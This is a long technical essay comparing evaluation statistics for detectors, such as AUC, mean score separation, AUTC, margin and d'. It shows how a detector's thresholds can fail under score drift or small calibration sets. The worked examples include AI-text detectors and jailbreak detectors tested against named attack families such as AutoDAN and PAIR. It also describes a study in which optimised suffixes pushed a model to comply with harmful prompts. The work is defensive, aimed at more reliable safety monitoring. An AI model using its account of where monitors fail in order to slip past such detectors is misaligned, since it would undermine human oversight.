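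Pencina and colleagues introduced the integrated discrimination improvement (IDI) to measure how much a new model improves on an old one. *Improving the Estimation of Prediction Increment Measures in Logistic and Survival Analysis* expresses it as the gain in TPR minus the increase in FPR, integrated over all cutoffs between 0 and 1. By the identity above, this equals the new model's separation minus the old model's. The two models can be of different kinds. *A simulation-based evaluation of machine learning models for clinical decision support* uses the IDI to compare hospital readmission models of different classes, as well as models with different predictors. Going from Method A to Method B would give an IDI of 0.434, even though the AUC falls.

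Hilden and Gerds, in *A note on the evaluation of novel biomarkers*, warn against relying on the IDI because poorly calibrated models can appear to be better. A small example shows how this happens. Suppose half of all responses are unwanted, and a model gives half of the responses a probability of 0.3 and the other half 0.7. Both probabilities are correct. Now make the model overconfident by replacing them with more extreme values:

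| Probabilities | Separation | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.16 | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for unwanted, 0 for acceptable), so lower is better. Exaggerating the probabilities more than doubles the separation, but it makes them worse and leaves the ranking unchanged. The IDI between the first model and the last is 0.24, although the last model uses no new information.

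In *The Net Reclassification Index (NRI)*, Fan, Feng and colleagues (2015) report a similar fault in a related statistic, the NRI, which counts how often a new model moves risks in the right direction. They prove that adding an uninformative marker can make the NRI positive when the risk model is wrong. They also note that measures derived from the ROC curve and the Brier score cannot be large merely because a model fits badly.

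The objection applies even more strongly to similarity scores, because a harmful response has no correct cosine. A researcher can check whether a model's probabilities are too extreme by comparing them with the correct values, but no such check can show whether a large separation between similarity scores reflects better detection or just a wider scale.

### The Area Under the Threshold Curve

Humblot-Renaux and co-authors proposed the Area Under the Threshold Curve (AUTC) in 2023 for out-of-distribution detection, the task of recognising inputs unlike a model's training data. They objected that AUC takes little account of the threshold, and wanted a statistic that penalises poor separation between the two classes. *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* (2025), a study of arc welding, describes AUTC as measuring score separability and calls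 the choice of threshold critical in real applications.

To calculate AUTC, researchers scale the scores to run from 0 to 1 and plot the FPR and the miss rate (1 − TPR) against the threshold. AUTC is the average of the areas under these two curves, so lower is better. The area under the FPR is M₀, the mean acceptable score, and the area under the miss rate is 1 − M₁, where M₁ is the mean unwanted score. Therefore

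AUTC = (M₀ + 1 − M₁)/2 = (1 − separation)/2.

On scores scaled to 0–1, AUTC thus contains the same information as separation and ranks methods in the same order. It is zero only if every unwanted response scores 1 and every acceptable one scores 0. A detector that gives every unwanted response 0.6 and every acceptable one 0.4 ranks the responses perfectly, but its AUTC is 0.4, not much better than the 0.5 it would get by giving every response the same score.

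*Threshold Choice Methods* (Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri, 2011) derived this quantity before it had its current name. The paper defined it as the expected loss of a detector whose threshold is chosen uniformly at random on the score scale, when every balance between the two kinds of error is equally likely. This loss also equals the mean absolute error averaged over the two classes, where the error is a score's distance from 1 for unwanted responses and from 0 for acceptable ones. Without rescaling, the loss is 0.477 for Method A and 0.26 for Method B. The paper describes it as a baseline for someone who chooses a threshold without looking at the model. Developers with a calibration set can do better, and Method A's high loss mostly comes from thresholds that none of them would choose.

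The scaling can also change the result. A common way to scale scores is to subtract the lowest and divide by the range. This raises Method A's separation to 0.51 and Method B's to 0.53, so their AUTCs are almost tied at 0.24 and 0.23. But the range depends on only the highest and lowest scores. If only the score of Method A's top unwanted response changed, from 0.84 to 0.99, the other nine scores would be squeezed into the lower part of the scale, and Method A's AUTC would worsen to 0.34.

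### Margin and overlap

People often use "well separated" to mean that a threshold can divide two classes without error. The margin, the lowest unwanted score minus the highest acceptable one, measures this directly. If it is positive, any threshold within the gap sorts every response correctly and the AUC is 1.

Margin, separation and AUC all summarise the same list of numbers. For each pair of an unwanted and an acceptable response, subtract the acceptable score from the unwanted one. Each method in the running example has 25 such gaps:

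| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of gaps above zero (AUC) | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Mean gap (separation) | 0.046 | 0.48 |
| Smallest gap (margin) | −0.01 | −0.15 |

Separation is an average of gaps, so it can be large even when some gaps are negative. This means a large separation does not guarantee a positive margin. The margin depends on only two responses, and adding more can shrink it but never widen it. A positive margin in a small test set may therefore disappear in a larger one, whereas separation does not tend to fall as the sample grows.

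Wu, Flach and Ferri, in *An Improved Model Selection Heuristic for AUC*, combine order and distance in a "scored AUC", which adds up the positive gaps, counts the negative ones as zero and divides by the number of pairs. It is 0.046 for Method A and 0.49 for Method B. They prove that, for scores between 0 and 1,

separation ≤ scored AUC ≤ AUC.

A separation of 0.9 therefore guarantees an AUC of at least 0.9. A high AUC doesn't guarantee a large separation, because a method can rank every output correctly with tiny gaps between scores. Scored AUC also measures how quickly the ranking worsens as the scores of unwanted outputs drop. Lowering those scores by 0.025 would reduce Method A's AUC from 0.96 to 0.80 but leave Method B's at 0.88.

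The evidence is mixed on whether the size of the gaps helps identify the better ranking method. Wu and colleagues trained ten models at a time on 11 small datasets and selected the best one using a small validation set. Selecting by scored AUC gave a higher AUC on new data than selecting by AUC in 9 or 10 of the 11 datasets, depending on the type of model, though mostly by less than one percentage point. On six larger datasets, they found no significant difference. They also found scored AUC more robust to noise in an experiment with two artificial datasets. But Berrar (2014), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Ranking Measures With Respect to Robustness to Noise*, tested several types of noise on artificial and real data and found AUC more robust overall. Because Berrar's tests covered a wider range, it is hard to recommend scored AUC for its robustness.

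Overlap is the area under both classes' score distributions. It is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if the two classes can never get the same score. If a single threshold divides the scores more common among unwanted responses from those more common among acceptable ones, overlap equals 1 minus the largest value of TPR − FPR. This gives 0.2 for Method A and 0.4 for Method B. These estimates are rough because there are so few responses, and they tend to be too low because the threshold is chosen on the same data.

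Like AUC, overlap does not change under a strictly increasing transformation of the scores, so it can be small even when separation is small. Both can be zero, as in the earlier case of a score that ranks half of the unwanted responses above every acceptable one and the other half below. If the unwanted responses score 0.1 or 0.9 and the acceptable ones 0.5, both means are 0.5, but a rule that flags scores below 0.3 or above 0.7 would flag every unwanted response and no acceptable ones.

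## When do AUC and separation favour different methods?

If the scores in each class are normally distributed, AUC and standardised separation always favour the same one of two methods. Raw separation can still favour the other, because it depends on the scale of the scores. With other distributions, AUC and standardised separation can also favour different methods.

### Normally distributed scores

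Pick a random unwanted response and a random acceptable one, and subtract the second score from the first. If the scores in both classes are normally distributed, so is this difference. Its mean is the separation, and its variance is the sum of the two classes' variances, σ₊² + σ₋². AUC is the chance that the difference is above zero, so

AUC = Φ(separation / √(σ₊² + σ₋²)).

d′ is separation divided by the square root of half that sum, so this is the same as the earlier formula, Φ(d′/√2). *Interpreting the concordance statistic of a logistic regression model* derives the formula for medical risk factors and concludes that AUC then depends only on the standardised difference between the means. Since Φ is increasing, the method with the higher d′ also has the higher AUC. *ROC Analyses Based on Measuring Evidence Using the Relative Belief Ratio* proves that with normal scores, AUC is above 0.5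 exactly when the class to be detected has the higher mean, so the two statistics also agree on direction.

| d′ | AUC | Best accuracy with one threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.638 | 0.599 |
| 1 | 0.760 | 0.691 |
| 2 | 0.921 | 0.841 |
| 3 | 0.983 | 0.933 |
| 4 | 0.998 | 0.977 |

The last column is Φ(d′/2), which assumes both classes are equally common and equally spread out. It is always lower than AUC. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026), an audit of benchmarks for recognising unsafe situations, explains that picking the riskier of two scenes is easier than judging one scene alone. Under the normal model, Φ(d′/2) is about eight percentage points below AUC for AUCs between 0.77 and 0.90. A detector with an AUC of 0.92 may misjudge 16% of responses even at its best threshold.

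The formula often works well on real scores. Lin, Rabinovich and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Perceptually-Motivated Assessment of Photographic Consistency in Paired Clinical Photographs*, scored how alike the shooting conditions were in 134 before-and-after pairs of photographs of surgical patients and 134 pairs of photographs of unrelated people. The d′ was 2.15, for which the formula predicts an AUC of 0.936, and they measured 0.928. But *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* warns that real data do not follow the theoretical normal model, especially in small samples, and recommends calculating AUC directly from the ranks when the data are not normal.

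### The effect of rescaling

Methods A and B show how much the choice of scale matters:

| Statistic | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw separation | 0.046 | 0.48 |
| Separation after scaling each method's scores to 0–1 | 0.511 | 0.533 |
| Separation divided by the standard deviation of all ten scores | 1.52 | 1.33 |
| Separation divided by the pooled within-class standard deviation (d′) | 2.39 | 1.77 |
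| AUC | 0.96 | 0.88 |

Method B's tenfold lead in the first row comes almost entirely from its wider scale. Its scores span a range of 0.90 and Method A's span 0.09, so scaling both to the same range nearly removes the lead. Dividing by a standard deviation, as in the next two rows, puts Method A ahead.

Rescaling one method's scores can reverse the order in the first row. Multiplying Method A's scores by 11 would raise its separation to 0.506, above Method B's 0.48, and multiplying its threshold by 11 as well would leave every verdict the same. Differences in raw separation between methods therefore largely reflect the scales of their scores.

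Suppose instead that each method's scores were put on whichever increasing scale between 0 and 1 gave the largest separation. Separation on such a scale is the average of TPR − FPR over all thresholds, so the most favourable scale stretches the interval around the threshold where TPR − FPR is largest until it fills almost the whole range. Separation then approaches that largest value, which is 0.8 for Method A and 0.6 for Method B, so Method A is better, as it is on AUC. A method could also get a separation close to zero on an unfavourable scale, so a small raw gap is weak evidence against it.

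Raw gaps are easier to interpret within a single method because the unit stays the same, but the spread of the scores can still vary. In *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested a detector of stolen system prompts, the hidden instructions that turn a general chatbot into a specific product. The detector embeds a suspect chatbot's answers and measures their cosine similarity to the average answer of the original. Paraphrased copies of a prompt scored higher than unrelated prompts by an average of 0.091 on general-knowledge questions and 0.092 on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Yet the AUCs were 0.886 and 0.985, respectively. If the scores were normally distributed, these figures would imply that their spread was almost twice as large on the general-knowledge questions.

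### Scores that are not normal

A method can have an AUC of 1 with almost any positive separation. If it gives every unwanted response 0.801 and every acceptable one 0.800, its AUC is 1 and its separation is 0.001. A threshold of 0.8005 would classify every response in these data correctly, but a tiny drift in the scores could make that threshold useless.

The two statistics can even point in opposite directions. Suppose the five acceptable responses all score 0.2, and the five unwanted ones score 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The unwanted responses have a higher mean (0.26), so separation is +0.06. But only one of them outscores the acceptable responses, so AUC is 0.2. Dividing separation by a standard deviation cannot change its sign, so d′ is also positive, at 0.24, and the normal formula would give an AUC of 0.57.

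The two measures disagree here because separation depends on the width of the threshold intervals and AUC depends only on ranking. Between 0.2 and 0.9, the detector flags one unwanted response in five and no acceptable ones, so TPR − FPR is 0.2. Between 0.1 and 0.2, it flags every acceptable response and still only one unwanted response in five, so TPR − FPR is −0.8. Separation weights these differences by interval width, which gives 0.7 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.06. AUC is low because four unwanted responses rank below every acceptable one. A developer who wants to catch a few unwanted responses without flagging acceptable ones could still use this score with a threshold of 0.5. If a developer wanted reviewers to see the worst responses first, this score would show them one unwanted response and then all the acceptable ones before the other four.

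Statisticians face the same conflict when they choose a test for comparing two groups. *t-tests, non-parametric tests, and large studies* explains that the t-test tests whether the means are equal. The Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney test, which uses the same count of ordered pairs as AUC, generally tests whether a random member of one group has an even chance of exceeding a random member of the other. *Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney Test of No Group Discrimination* (2025) adds that the Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney test can detect any departure of AUC from 0.5, even when, as in the example, the TPR is above the FPR at some thresholds and below it at others. With enough data, the two tests could give significant results in opposite directions.

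AUC and separation can also favour different methods when one class contains two groups. Suppose half of the unwanted responses contain weapon instructions and half contain invented facts, and a method scores responses by their similarity to known weapon instructions. The weapon instructions score 0.9, while the invented facts score around 0.2, like acceptable responses. Each statistic is the average of its values for the two groups. AUC is (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75, because the method ranks all the weapon instructions above the acceptable responses but ranks the invented facts no better than chance. Separation is (0.7 + 0)/2 = 0.35.

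If a new version of the method gives the weapon instructions a score of 1, separation rises to 0.40, but AUC stays at 0.75 and the method is no better at finding invented facts. On an unbounded scale, separation could keep growing without limit, while d′ would level off because moving one group away from the other also increases the spread of the unwanted class. With two groups of equal size, d′ stays below √2, or about 1.41, for which the normal formula predicts an AUC of 0.84. Another method that scored both groups slightly but consistently above the acceptable responses would have a higher AUC and a smaller separation. Calculating both statistics for each type of unwanted response would show how well a method detects each type.

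Separation is more informative than AUC when several methods have an AUC of 1. Suppose two methods both score acceptable responses between 0.1 and 0.2. One scores unwanted responses between 0.3 and 0.4, and the other between 0.8 and 0.9, with the same spread. Both have an AUC of 1, but their separations are 0.2 and 0.7, and the second method's d′ is 3.5 times as large. Since the scale and the spread are the same, the second method can tolerate more noise before the scores of the two groups overlap.

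This advantage disappears if researchers calculate d′ from AUC instead of from the scores. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of how post-training changes language models' answers, converts AUC into d′. An AUC of 1 would give an infinite d′, so the study caps AUC at 1 − 1/(2m), where m is the size of the smaller class. Every method with an AUC of 1 on a given test therefore gets the same maximum d′, which rises from 3.64 with 100 pairs of statements to 4.54 with 748.

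### Detectors of AI-written text

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, report both AUC and raw separation, which they call Δ-Mean, for four detectors. They collected 1,992 passages that people had written before 2020: news articles, blog posts, product reviews, restaurant reviews, novel excerpts and résumés. Four language models then each wrote 1,992 passages to match. The detectors were three commercial products (Pangram, OriginalityAI and GPTZero) and an open-source classifier based on the language model RoBERTa. Each gives a score from 0 to 1, with higher scores for text more likely to be AI-written.

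Averaging their results over the 24 combinations of language model and genre, with equal weight for each, gives:

| Detector | AUC | Separation |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.9998 | 0.959 |
| OriginalityAI | 0.998 | 0.890 |
| GPTZero | 0.986 | 0.972 |
| RoBERTa | 0.564 | 0.071 |

GPTZero is third on AUC and first on separation. In 14 of the 24 combinations, OriginalityAI has the higher AUC and GPTZero the larger separation. The difference is greatest for novel excerpts written by Claude Opus 4. On these, OriginalityAI has an AUC of 0.9999 and a separation of 0.418, while GPTZero has an AUC of 0.9815 and a separation of 0.963.

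GPTZero's scores are nearly all close to 0 or 1. Raising its threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 leaves its FPR at 0.7% and increases its miss rate by no more than 0.05 percentage points for any of the four models. A score that is always 0 or 1 has a separation of TPR − FPR and an AUC of (1 + TPR − FPR)/2, so either statistic determines the other. For the Claude Opus 4 novels, TPR − FPR is 0.963, which gives an AUC of 0.9815, exactly the value that Jabarian and Imas report. Scores this close to 0 or 1 make separation about as large as possible for a given quality of detection. They also lower GPTZero's AUC somewhat, because the AI-written passages it misses score no higher than most human ones.

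OriginalityAI's scores for AI-written novels vary widely, but its scores for human novels are very close to zero. At 0.0032, the threshold that maximises its TPR − FPR for novels, it misses 0.2% of the Claude Opus 4 novels, while GPTZero misses 3.2% at its own best threshold. But at a threshold of 0.5, across all genres, OriginalityAI misses 37% of Claude Opus 4's texts and GPTZero misses 3%. AUC therefore favours the detector that works better for someone who can fit a threshold to each genre, while separation favours the one that works better for someone who treats 0.5 as the boundary. Jabarian and Imas chose the best thresholds on the same passages they used for testing, so the very low error rates are somewhat optimistic.

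OriginalityAI's AUC of 0.9999 on novels leaves almost no overlap between the two kinds of text, so Jabarian and Imas's statement that a small Δ-Mean implies "potentially significant overlap" is misleading in this case. The novels written by GPT-4.1 are an even clearer example, since Pangram and OriginalityAI both have an AUC of 1.0000 on them but separations of 1.000 and 0.709. Stretching the low end of OriginalityAI's scale would remove most of that difference without improving detection.

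RoBERTa has a positive separation but an AUC below 0.5 in seven of its 24 combinations, all of them news articles or résumés. For news articles by Claude Sonnet 4, separation is +0.035 and AUC is 0.396. The detector therefore ranks most pairs the wrong way round, though a developer who looked only at the means would conclude that it works weakly. The likely cause is a minority of human passages with very low scores, which pull down the human mean. Across all genres, RoBERTa gives about 90% of human passages a score above 0.9, but 2.3% of them score below 0.1, compared with 0.25% of Claude Sonnet 4's passages. Near the top of the scale, where most passages fall, human news articles tend to score slightly higher than AI-written ones.

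These results apply to the 2025 versions of the detectors. Epoch AI has since tested newer versions of all three commercial products. The Decoder reports that these versions still caught almost all plain AI-written text but missed up to one in five texts in which a model imitated a particular author's style.

### A low signal-to-noise ratio with a high AUC

Some studies calculate separation and AUC on different things, so the two numbers cannot be compared directly. In *The Geometry of Jailbreaks*, Xu examined how a small language model, Llama 3.2 1B, represents its own responses to harmful requests. Xu gave the model 800 harmful prompts, each with a suffix optimised to make it comply. The model still refused 752 times and complied 47 times, and one response was unclassified. At each layer, the model computes a vector for each token, called a hidden state. For each response, Xu averaged the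 hidden states of the first eight tokens at every layer.

Xu measured separation with a signal-to-noise ratio,

SNR = ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖² / (s₊ + s₋),

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the mean vectors of the two classes, and s₊ and s₋ measure how widely each class scatters around its mean. The ratio peaked at 0.275, at layer 9. Xu then built a detector at that layer. Its score is a response's average distance to the five nearest refusals in the training data, minus its average distance to the five nearest harmful answers. On test data, this score had an AUC of 0.960.

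If the hidden states were single numbers with normal distributions, an SNR of 0.275 would correspond to an AUC of Φ(√0.275), or about 0.70. But hidden states have many dimensions, and SNR sums the variance across all of them, including those in which the classes do not differ. Suppose vectors have 100 entries, each with a standard deviation of 1 in both classes, and the class means differ by 3 in one entry and not at all in the others. The SNR is only 9/(100 + 100) = 0.045, but a detector that uses only the informative entry has a d′ of 3 and an AUC of 0.983.

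In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) interprets such a ratio, the squared distance between the means divided by the total variance, as the squared d′ to expect along a randomly chosen direction. A good detector uses a direction that separates the classes better. If the whole difference between Xu's class means lay along one direction, and that direction had 9% of the total scatter, a normally distributed score along it would reach an AUC of 0.96.

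Xu's score is also more flexible than a single direction. Because it compares each response with its nearest neighbours, it can detect scattered harmful answers even if their mean is close to the refusals' mean. On average, the harmful answers in the test set were slightly closer to the refusals (2.911) than to the harmful training examples (2.976). If these distances come from layer 9, the harmful answers' mean score is slightly below zero. AUC can still be high if the refusals score even lower.

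Xu also used different data for the two numbers, calculating SNR on the training set, with 33 harmful answers, and AUC on a test set with 14 harmful answers and 226 refusals. The standard error of the AUC is about 0.04 by Hanley and McNeil's formula. Xu reports an accuracy of 0.883 and an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.481. Together these imply that, at the threshold used, the detector caught 13 of the 14 harmful answers and wrongly flagged 27 of the 226 refusals.

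## Why can a detector with a high AUC have a fragile threshold?

A deployed detector runs at one threshold, and that threshold can fail while AUC remains high, for any of four reasons:

- Many scores lie close to the threshold, so a small change in the scores alters many verdicts.
- The scores of acceptable responses shift after the developer has chosen the threshold.
- The developer had too few examples to place the threshold accurately.
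- One type of unwanted response scores just below the threshold.

### Scores crowded near the threshold

Method A catches four of the five unwanted responses with a threshold of 0.805. Any threshold between 0.80 and 0.81 would give the same verdicts, but at 0.795 the detector would also flag an acceptable response, and at 0.815 it would miss a second unwanted one. Method B's verdicts stay the same for any threshold between 0.35 and 0.85. Although Method A has the higher AUC, its range of equivalent thresholds is only one fiftieth as wide.

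A narrow interval does no harm while the scores don't change, because a developer can set a threshold to three decimal places. It becomes a problem when the same kind of response starts to score slightly differently. *The curious case of the test set AUROC* (Roberts, Hazan and colleagues, 2023) suggests testing for this by adding random noise to the scores and recalculating AUC. When the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.03, Method A's AUC falls from 0.96 to an average of 0.83, while Method B's stays at 0.88.

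A threshold can also be fragile when scores are bunched far from it. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2026) compares several methods of scoring whether an attack on a model has succeeded. On one dataset, the paper's own method has an F1 score between 0.81 and 0.92 at every threshold from 0.05 to 0.75. The F1 scores of two competing methods drop sharply above a threshold of 0.5 because most of the scores they assign are near zero. The customary threshold of 0.5 is therefore at the edge of the usable range for both of these methods.

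### Shifts in the scores

Adding the same amount to every score leaves AUC and separation exactly unchanged, because the gap between each unwanted response and each acceptable one stays the same. A fixed threshold, however, now cuts both classes in a different place. Suppose the scores in each class follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the means are 2 apart, and the developer has set the threshold for an FPR of 5%:

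| Shift of all scores, in standard deviations | FPR | TPR | AUC | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.4% | 26% | 0.92 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 1.6% | 44% | 0.92 | 2 |
| 0 | 5% | 64% | 0.92 | 2 |
| +0.5 | 13% | 80% | 0.92 | 2 |
| +1 | 26% | 91% | 0.92 | 2 |

An upward shift of one standard deviation multiplies the false alarms by five. A downward shift of the same size removes nearly all of them, but the detector then misses three quarters of the unwanted responses. These misses are harder to notice than false alarms because reviewers do not see them.

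The problem would barely show in the AUC even if the old and new data were pooled. With half of the responses from before the upward shift and half from after it, the AUC would be 0.90 instead of 0.92, while the FPR on the newer half would be 26%.

In 2023, machine-learning papers commonly reported AUC on both a validation set, which developers use to choose the threshold, and a test set. Roberts and colleagues pointed out that year that both AUCs can be good even when the scores differ so much between the two sets that the best threshold for one is wrong for the other. Announcing the paper's publication in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, their research group at Cambridge warned that reporting AUC alone gives an optimistic picture of performance (CMIH, 2024).

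Later studies have found such shifts in several kinds of detector. *Specificity Bias and the Wikipedia Paradox* (2026) describes a detector of AI-written text that had an AUC of 0.908 on Wikipedia, an unfamiliar domain. Its scores had shifted, so the default threshold of 0.5 was badly placed, and moving it could largely fix the problem. A second detector had an AUC of only 0.806. The paper attributes its many false alarms to poor ranking, which moving the threshold would not correct.

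In *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), Fomin tested a classifier of malicious prompts on datasets it was not trained on. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 on two of the datasets to 0.73 on another. Using 0.5 everywhere instead lowered F1 by 17 percentage points on one dataset and by less than one point on two others, so a developer who tested only on those two would have had no reason to doubt the 0.5 threshold.

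A change in the spread of scores can affect the error rate at a fixed threshold as much as a change in the mean. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) examines detectors of AI-written text whose scores for human writing vary more as the text gets shorter. If a score is an average over tokens, and the tokens vary independently, its standard deviation is about 3.2 times as large for 20 tokens as for 200. A threshold set for an FPR of 1% on the longer texts would then flag 23% of the shorter ones, even if the mean stayed the same.

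The overall FPR can also hide differences between groups of acceptable texts. *NormDetect* (2026), which concerns websites with separate sections such as news, reviews and recipes, warns that a threshold with the intended FPR on pooled data can flag far more human text in one section than in others. If that section later makes up a larger share of the text, the overall FPR will rise even though no section's scores have changed.

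### Does a large separation protect a threshold?

Method B's wide gap seems to protect its threshold against shifts in the scores. If the scores of acceptable responses rise by 0.03 while those of unwanted responses stay the same, Method A's acceptable responses score 0.83, 0.81, 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and its FPR at a threshold of 0.805 rises from 0 to 2 in 5. Method B's highest acceptable score rises from 0.35 to 0.38, still far below its threshold of 0.5, so its FPR stays at 0.

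But 0.03 is a large drift for Method A and a small one for Method B. It is 1.56 times Method A's pooled standard deviation of 0.019. The equivalent drift for Method B, with a pooled standard deviation of 0.271, is 0.42:

| Drift of acceptable scores | Method A: FPR at 0.805 | Method A: AUC | Method B: FPR at 0.5 | Method B: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.96 | 0 | 0.88 |
| 0.03 for both | 2 in 5 | 0.74 | 0 | 0.88 |
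| 1.56 pooled standard deviations | 2 in 5 | 0.74 | 3 in 5 | 0.60 |

Method B does worse when the drift is measured this way, but the result depends on the unit. If the drift were 1.56 standard deviations of Method B's acceptable scores alone, it would be 0.21, which gives an FPR of 1 in 5.

Which comparison is fairer depends on what causes the drift. If a component shared by all embeddings compresses Method A's scores into a narrow band, as in the earlier example, it shrinks the drift along with the gaps, so a change of 0.12 in the cosine of the individual components would move the score by only 0.03. An error of fixed size, such as rounding, does not shrink and would hurt Method A more. A gap protects a threshold only if it is large relative to the expected drift, which separation does not measure.

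Roberts and colleagues suggest measuring the gap between classes and the drift between datasets on the same scale. They use the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far the scores of one group would have to move to match those of another. In their example, the two classes are 0.04 apart in the validation data and 0.56 apart in the test data, while each class has moved by 0.38 between the two datasets. A threshold placed within the validation gap would be unlikely to still work after a drift almost ten times as large as that gap.

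They also propose a drift score, which squares the changes in TPR and FPR at each threshold and integrates them over the whole scale. The score is less helpful for a detector with a fixed threshold because, like separation, it gives most of its weight to thresholds that nobody would use. For the drift of 0.03, the score is 0.013 for Method A and 0.008 for Method B, although Method A's FPR at its threshold rises by 40 percentage points and Method B's does not change.

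### Thresholds estimated from few examples

A developer can avoid a shift by calibrating on the kind of data the detector will be used on, but the calibration set is only a sample. At a target FPR of 5%, only ten of 200 acceptable calibration responses score at or above the threshold. The lowest of those ten scores determines the threshold, so another sample would have given a different one.

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) gives the exact distribution of this error. If the scores have no ties and later responses come from the same source as the n calibration responses, the true FPR follows a Beta(l, n + 1 − l) distribution, where l is (n + 1) times the target FPR, rounded down. With 200 calibration responses and a target of 5%, this is Beta(10, 191), which has a mean of 5.0%. The true FPR then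 has a 90% chance of lying between 2.7% and 7.7%.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives a simpler formula for the variance at a target FPR of α:

α(1 − α)/(n + 2).

The standard deviation is therefore 1.5 percentage points with 200 calibration responses and 0.7 with 1,000. Angelopoulos and Bates consider 1,000 responses enough for most purposes.

Neither formula contains the AUC, so a nearly perfect detector and a useless one have the same uncertainty about their FPR. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) illustrates this with probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity to recognise unsafe prompts. A threshold set for a 5% FPR on harmless prompts from another source produced too many false alarms on the safe prompts of the test set. The researchers then randomly split 250 safe test prompts in half, calibrated on one half and tested on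 the other, and repeated this 100 times. The FPR averaged close to 5.0%, as it would for any score, but the share of unsafe prompts caught ranged from 6% for one method to 86% for another. The FPR also varies between splits, because the true FPR of a threshold set on 125 prompts has a standard deviation of 1.9 percentage points.

Developers often treat the target FPR as an upper limit, but choosing a threshold on an ordinary calibration set does not guarantee that the true FPR stays within it. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated 1,000 datasets of 1,000 items each, with normally distributed scores and class means two standard deviations apart. For each dataset, they chose the lowest threshold with an observed FPR of no more than 5%. The true FPR exceeded 5% for about half of these thresholds.

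Tong and colleagues calculate that a developer needs at least 59 acceptable examples to be 95% sure of keeping the false positive rate below 5%. With 200 examples, their formula allows only four to score above the threshold, instead of about ten. For the score distributions in their simulation, this stricter threshold would lower the TPR from about 64% to about 52%.

### Unwanted responses just below the threshold

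Suppose a detector's threshold is set for an FPR of 5%, and every response of one unwanted type scores just below it but higher than 94% of acceptable responses. The AUC for that type is 0.94, yet the detector catches none of it. Lowering the threshold slightly would catch all of it. If the type is rare, the failure will not be visible in the overall TPR either.

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, found cases very close to this one. They studied detectors of jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model comply with requests that it would otherwise refuse. These detectors score prompts instead of responses, but they turn scores into flags in the same way. Four of them use signals from inside the model:

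- MTK compares a prompt's internal representations with those of stored harmless and malicious prompts.
- GradSafe makes a similar comparison using gradients, which measure how the model's parameters would change in training.
- HiddenDetect looks for internal signs that the model is about to refuse.
- A linear probe classifies the model's internal activity with a logistic regression.

For comparison, Tehabsim and colleagues added a simple detector based on perplexity, which measures how unlikely a text is according to a language model. They tested all five detectors on twelve families of jailbreaks and four small chat models from 2023 and 2024.

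They first set each threshold for an FPR of 5% on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions. They then measured the FPR on 500 harmless prompts from ToxicChat, which contains messages from real users:

| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
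| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

MTK's FPR was between 2.3 and 5.4 times the target. The small calibration set cannot explain most of these results, because Tehabsim and colleagues calculate that chance alone would rarely produce an FPR above about 9%. MTK's FPR was lower when they calibrated it on equally small samples from ToxicChat instead of Dolly. On WildChat, another collection of real users' prompts, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model had an FPR above 5%.

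Part of the shift probably arose because MTK and the linear probe had both used other Dolly prompts as examples of harmless text, which helped give Dolly prompts unusually low scores. GradSafe had not used Dolly prompts this way, but its FPR on Mistral was the highest of all.

Setting the thresholds on ToxicChat brought MTK's FPR back to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but MTK then missed many more jailbreaks. On Llama-2, its mean TPR over the twelve families fell from 0.965 to 0.570. Much of its apparent success with the Dolly threshold had depended on flagging almost a quarter of real users' harmless prompts.

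The average also concealed large differences between families. The table lists five of them, with MTK's TPR at the threshold set on ToxicChat and, in brackets, its AUC rounded to two decimal places:

| Family | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAA | 11% (0.94) | 0.2% (0.92) | 100% (0.98) | 3% (0.85) |
| Zulu | 3% (0.90) | 75% (0.98) | 69% (0.96) | 11% (0.87) |
| AutoDAN | 94% (0.97) | 96% (0.98) | 11% (0.93) | 74% (0.96) |
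| DrAttack | 58% (0.92) | 86% (0.96) | 12% (0.93) | 79% (0.96) |
| PAIR | 77% (0.94) | 83% (0.96) | 91% (0.98) | 73% (0.94) |

On Llama-2, SAA and PAIR have almost the same AUC (0.942 and 0.936), but MTK detects 11% of SAA prompts and 77% of PAIR prompts at the same threshold. If the scores were normally distributed with equal spread in both classes, an AUC of 0.942 would imply a TPR of about 0.72 at an FPR of 5%.

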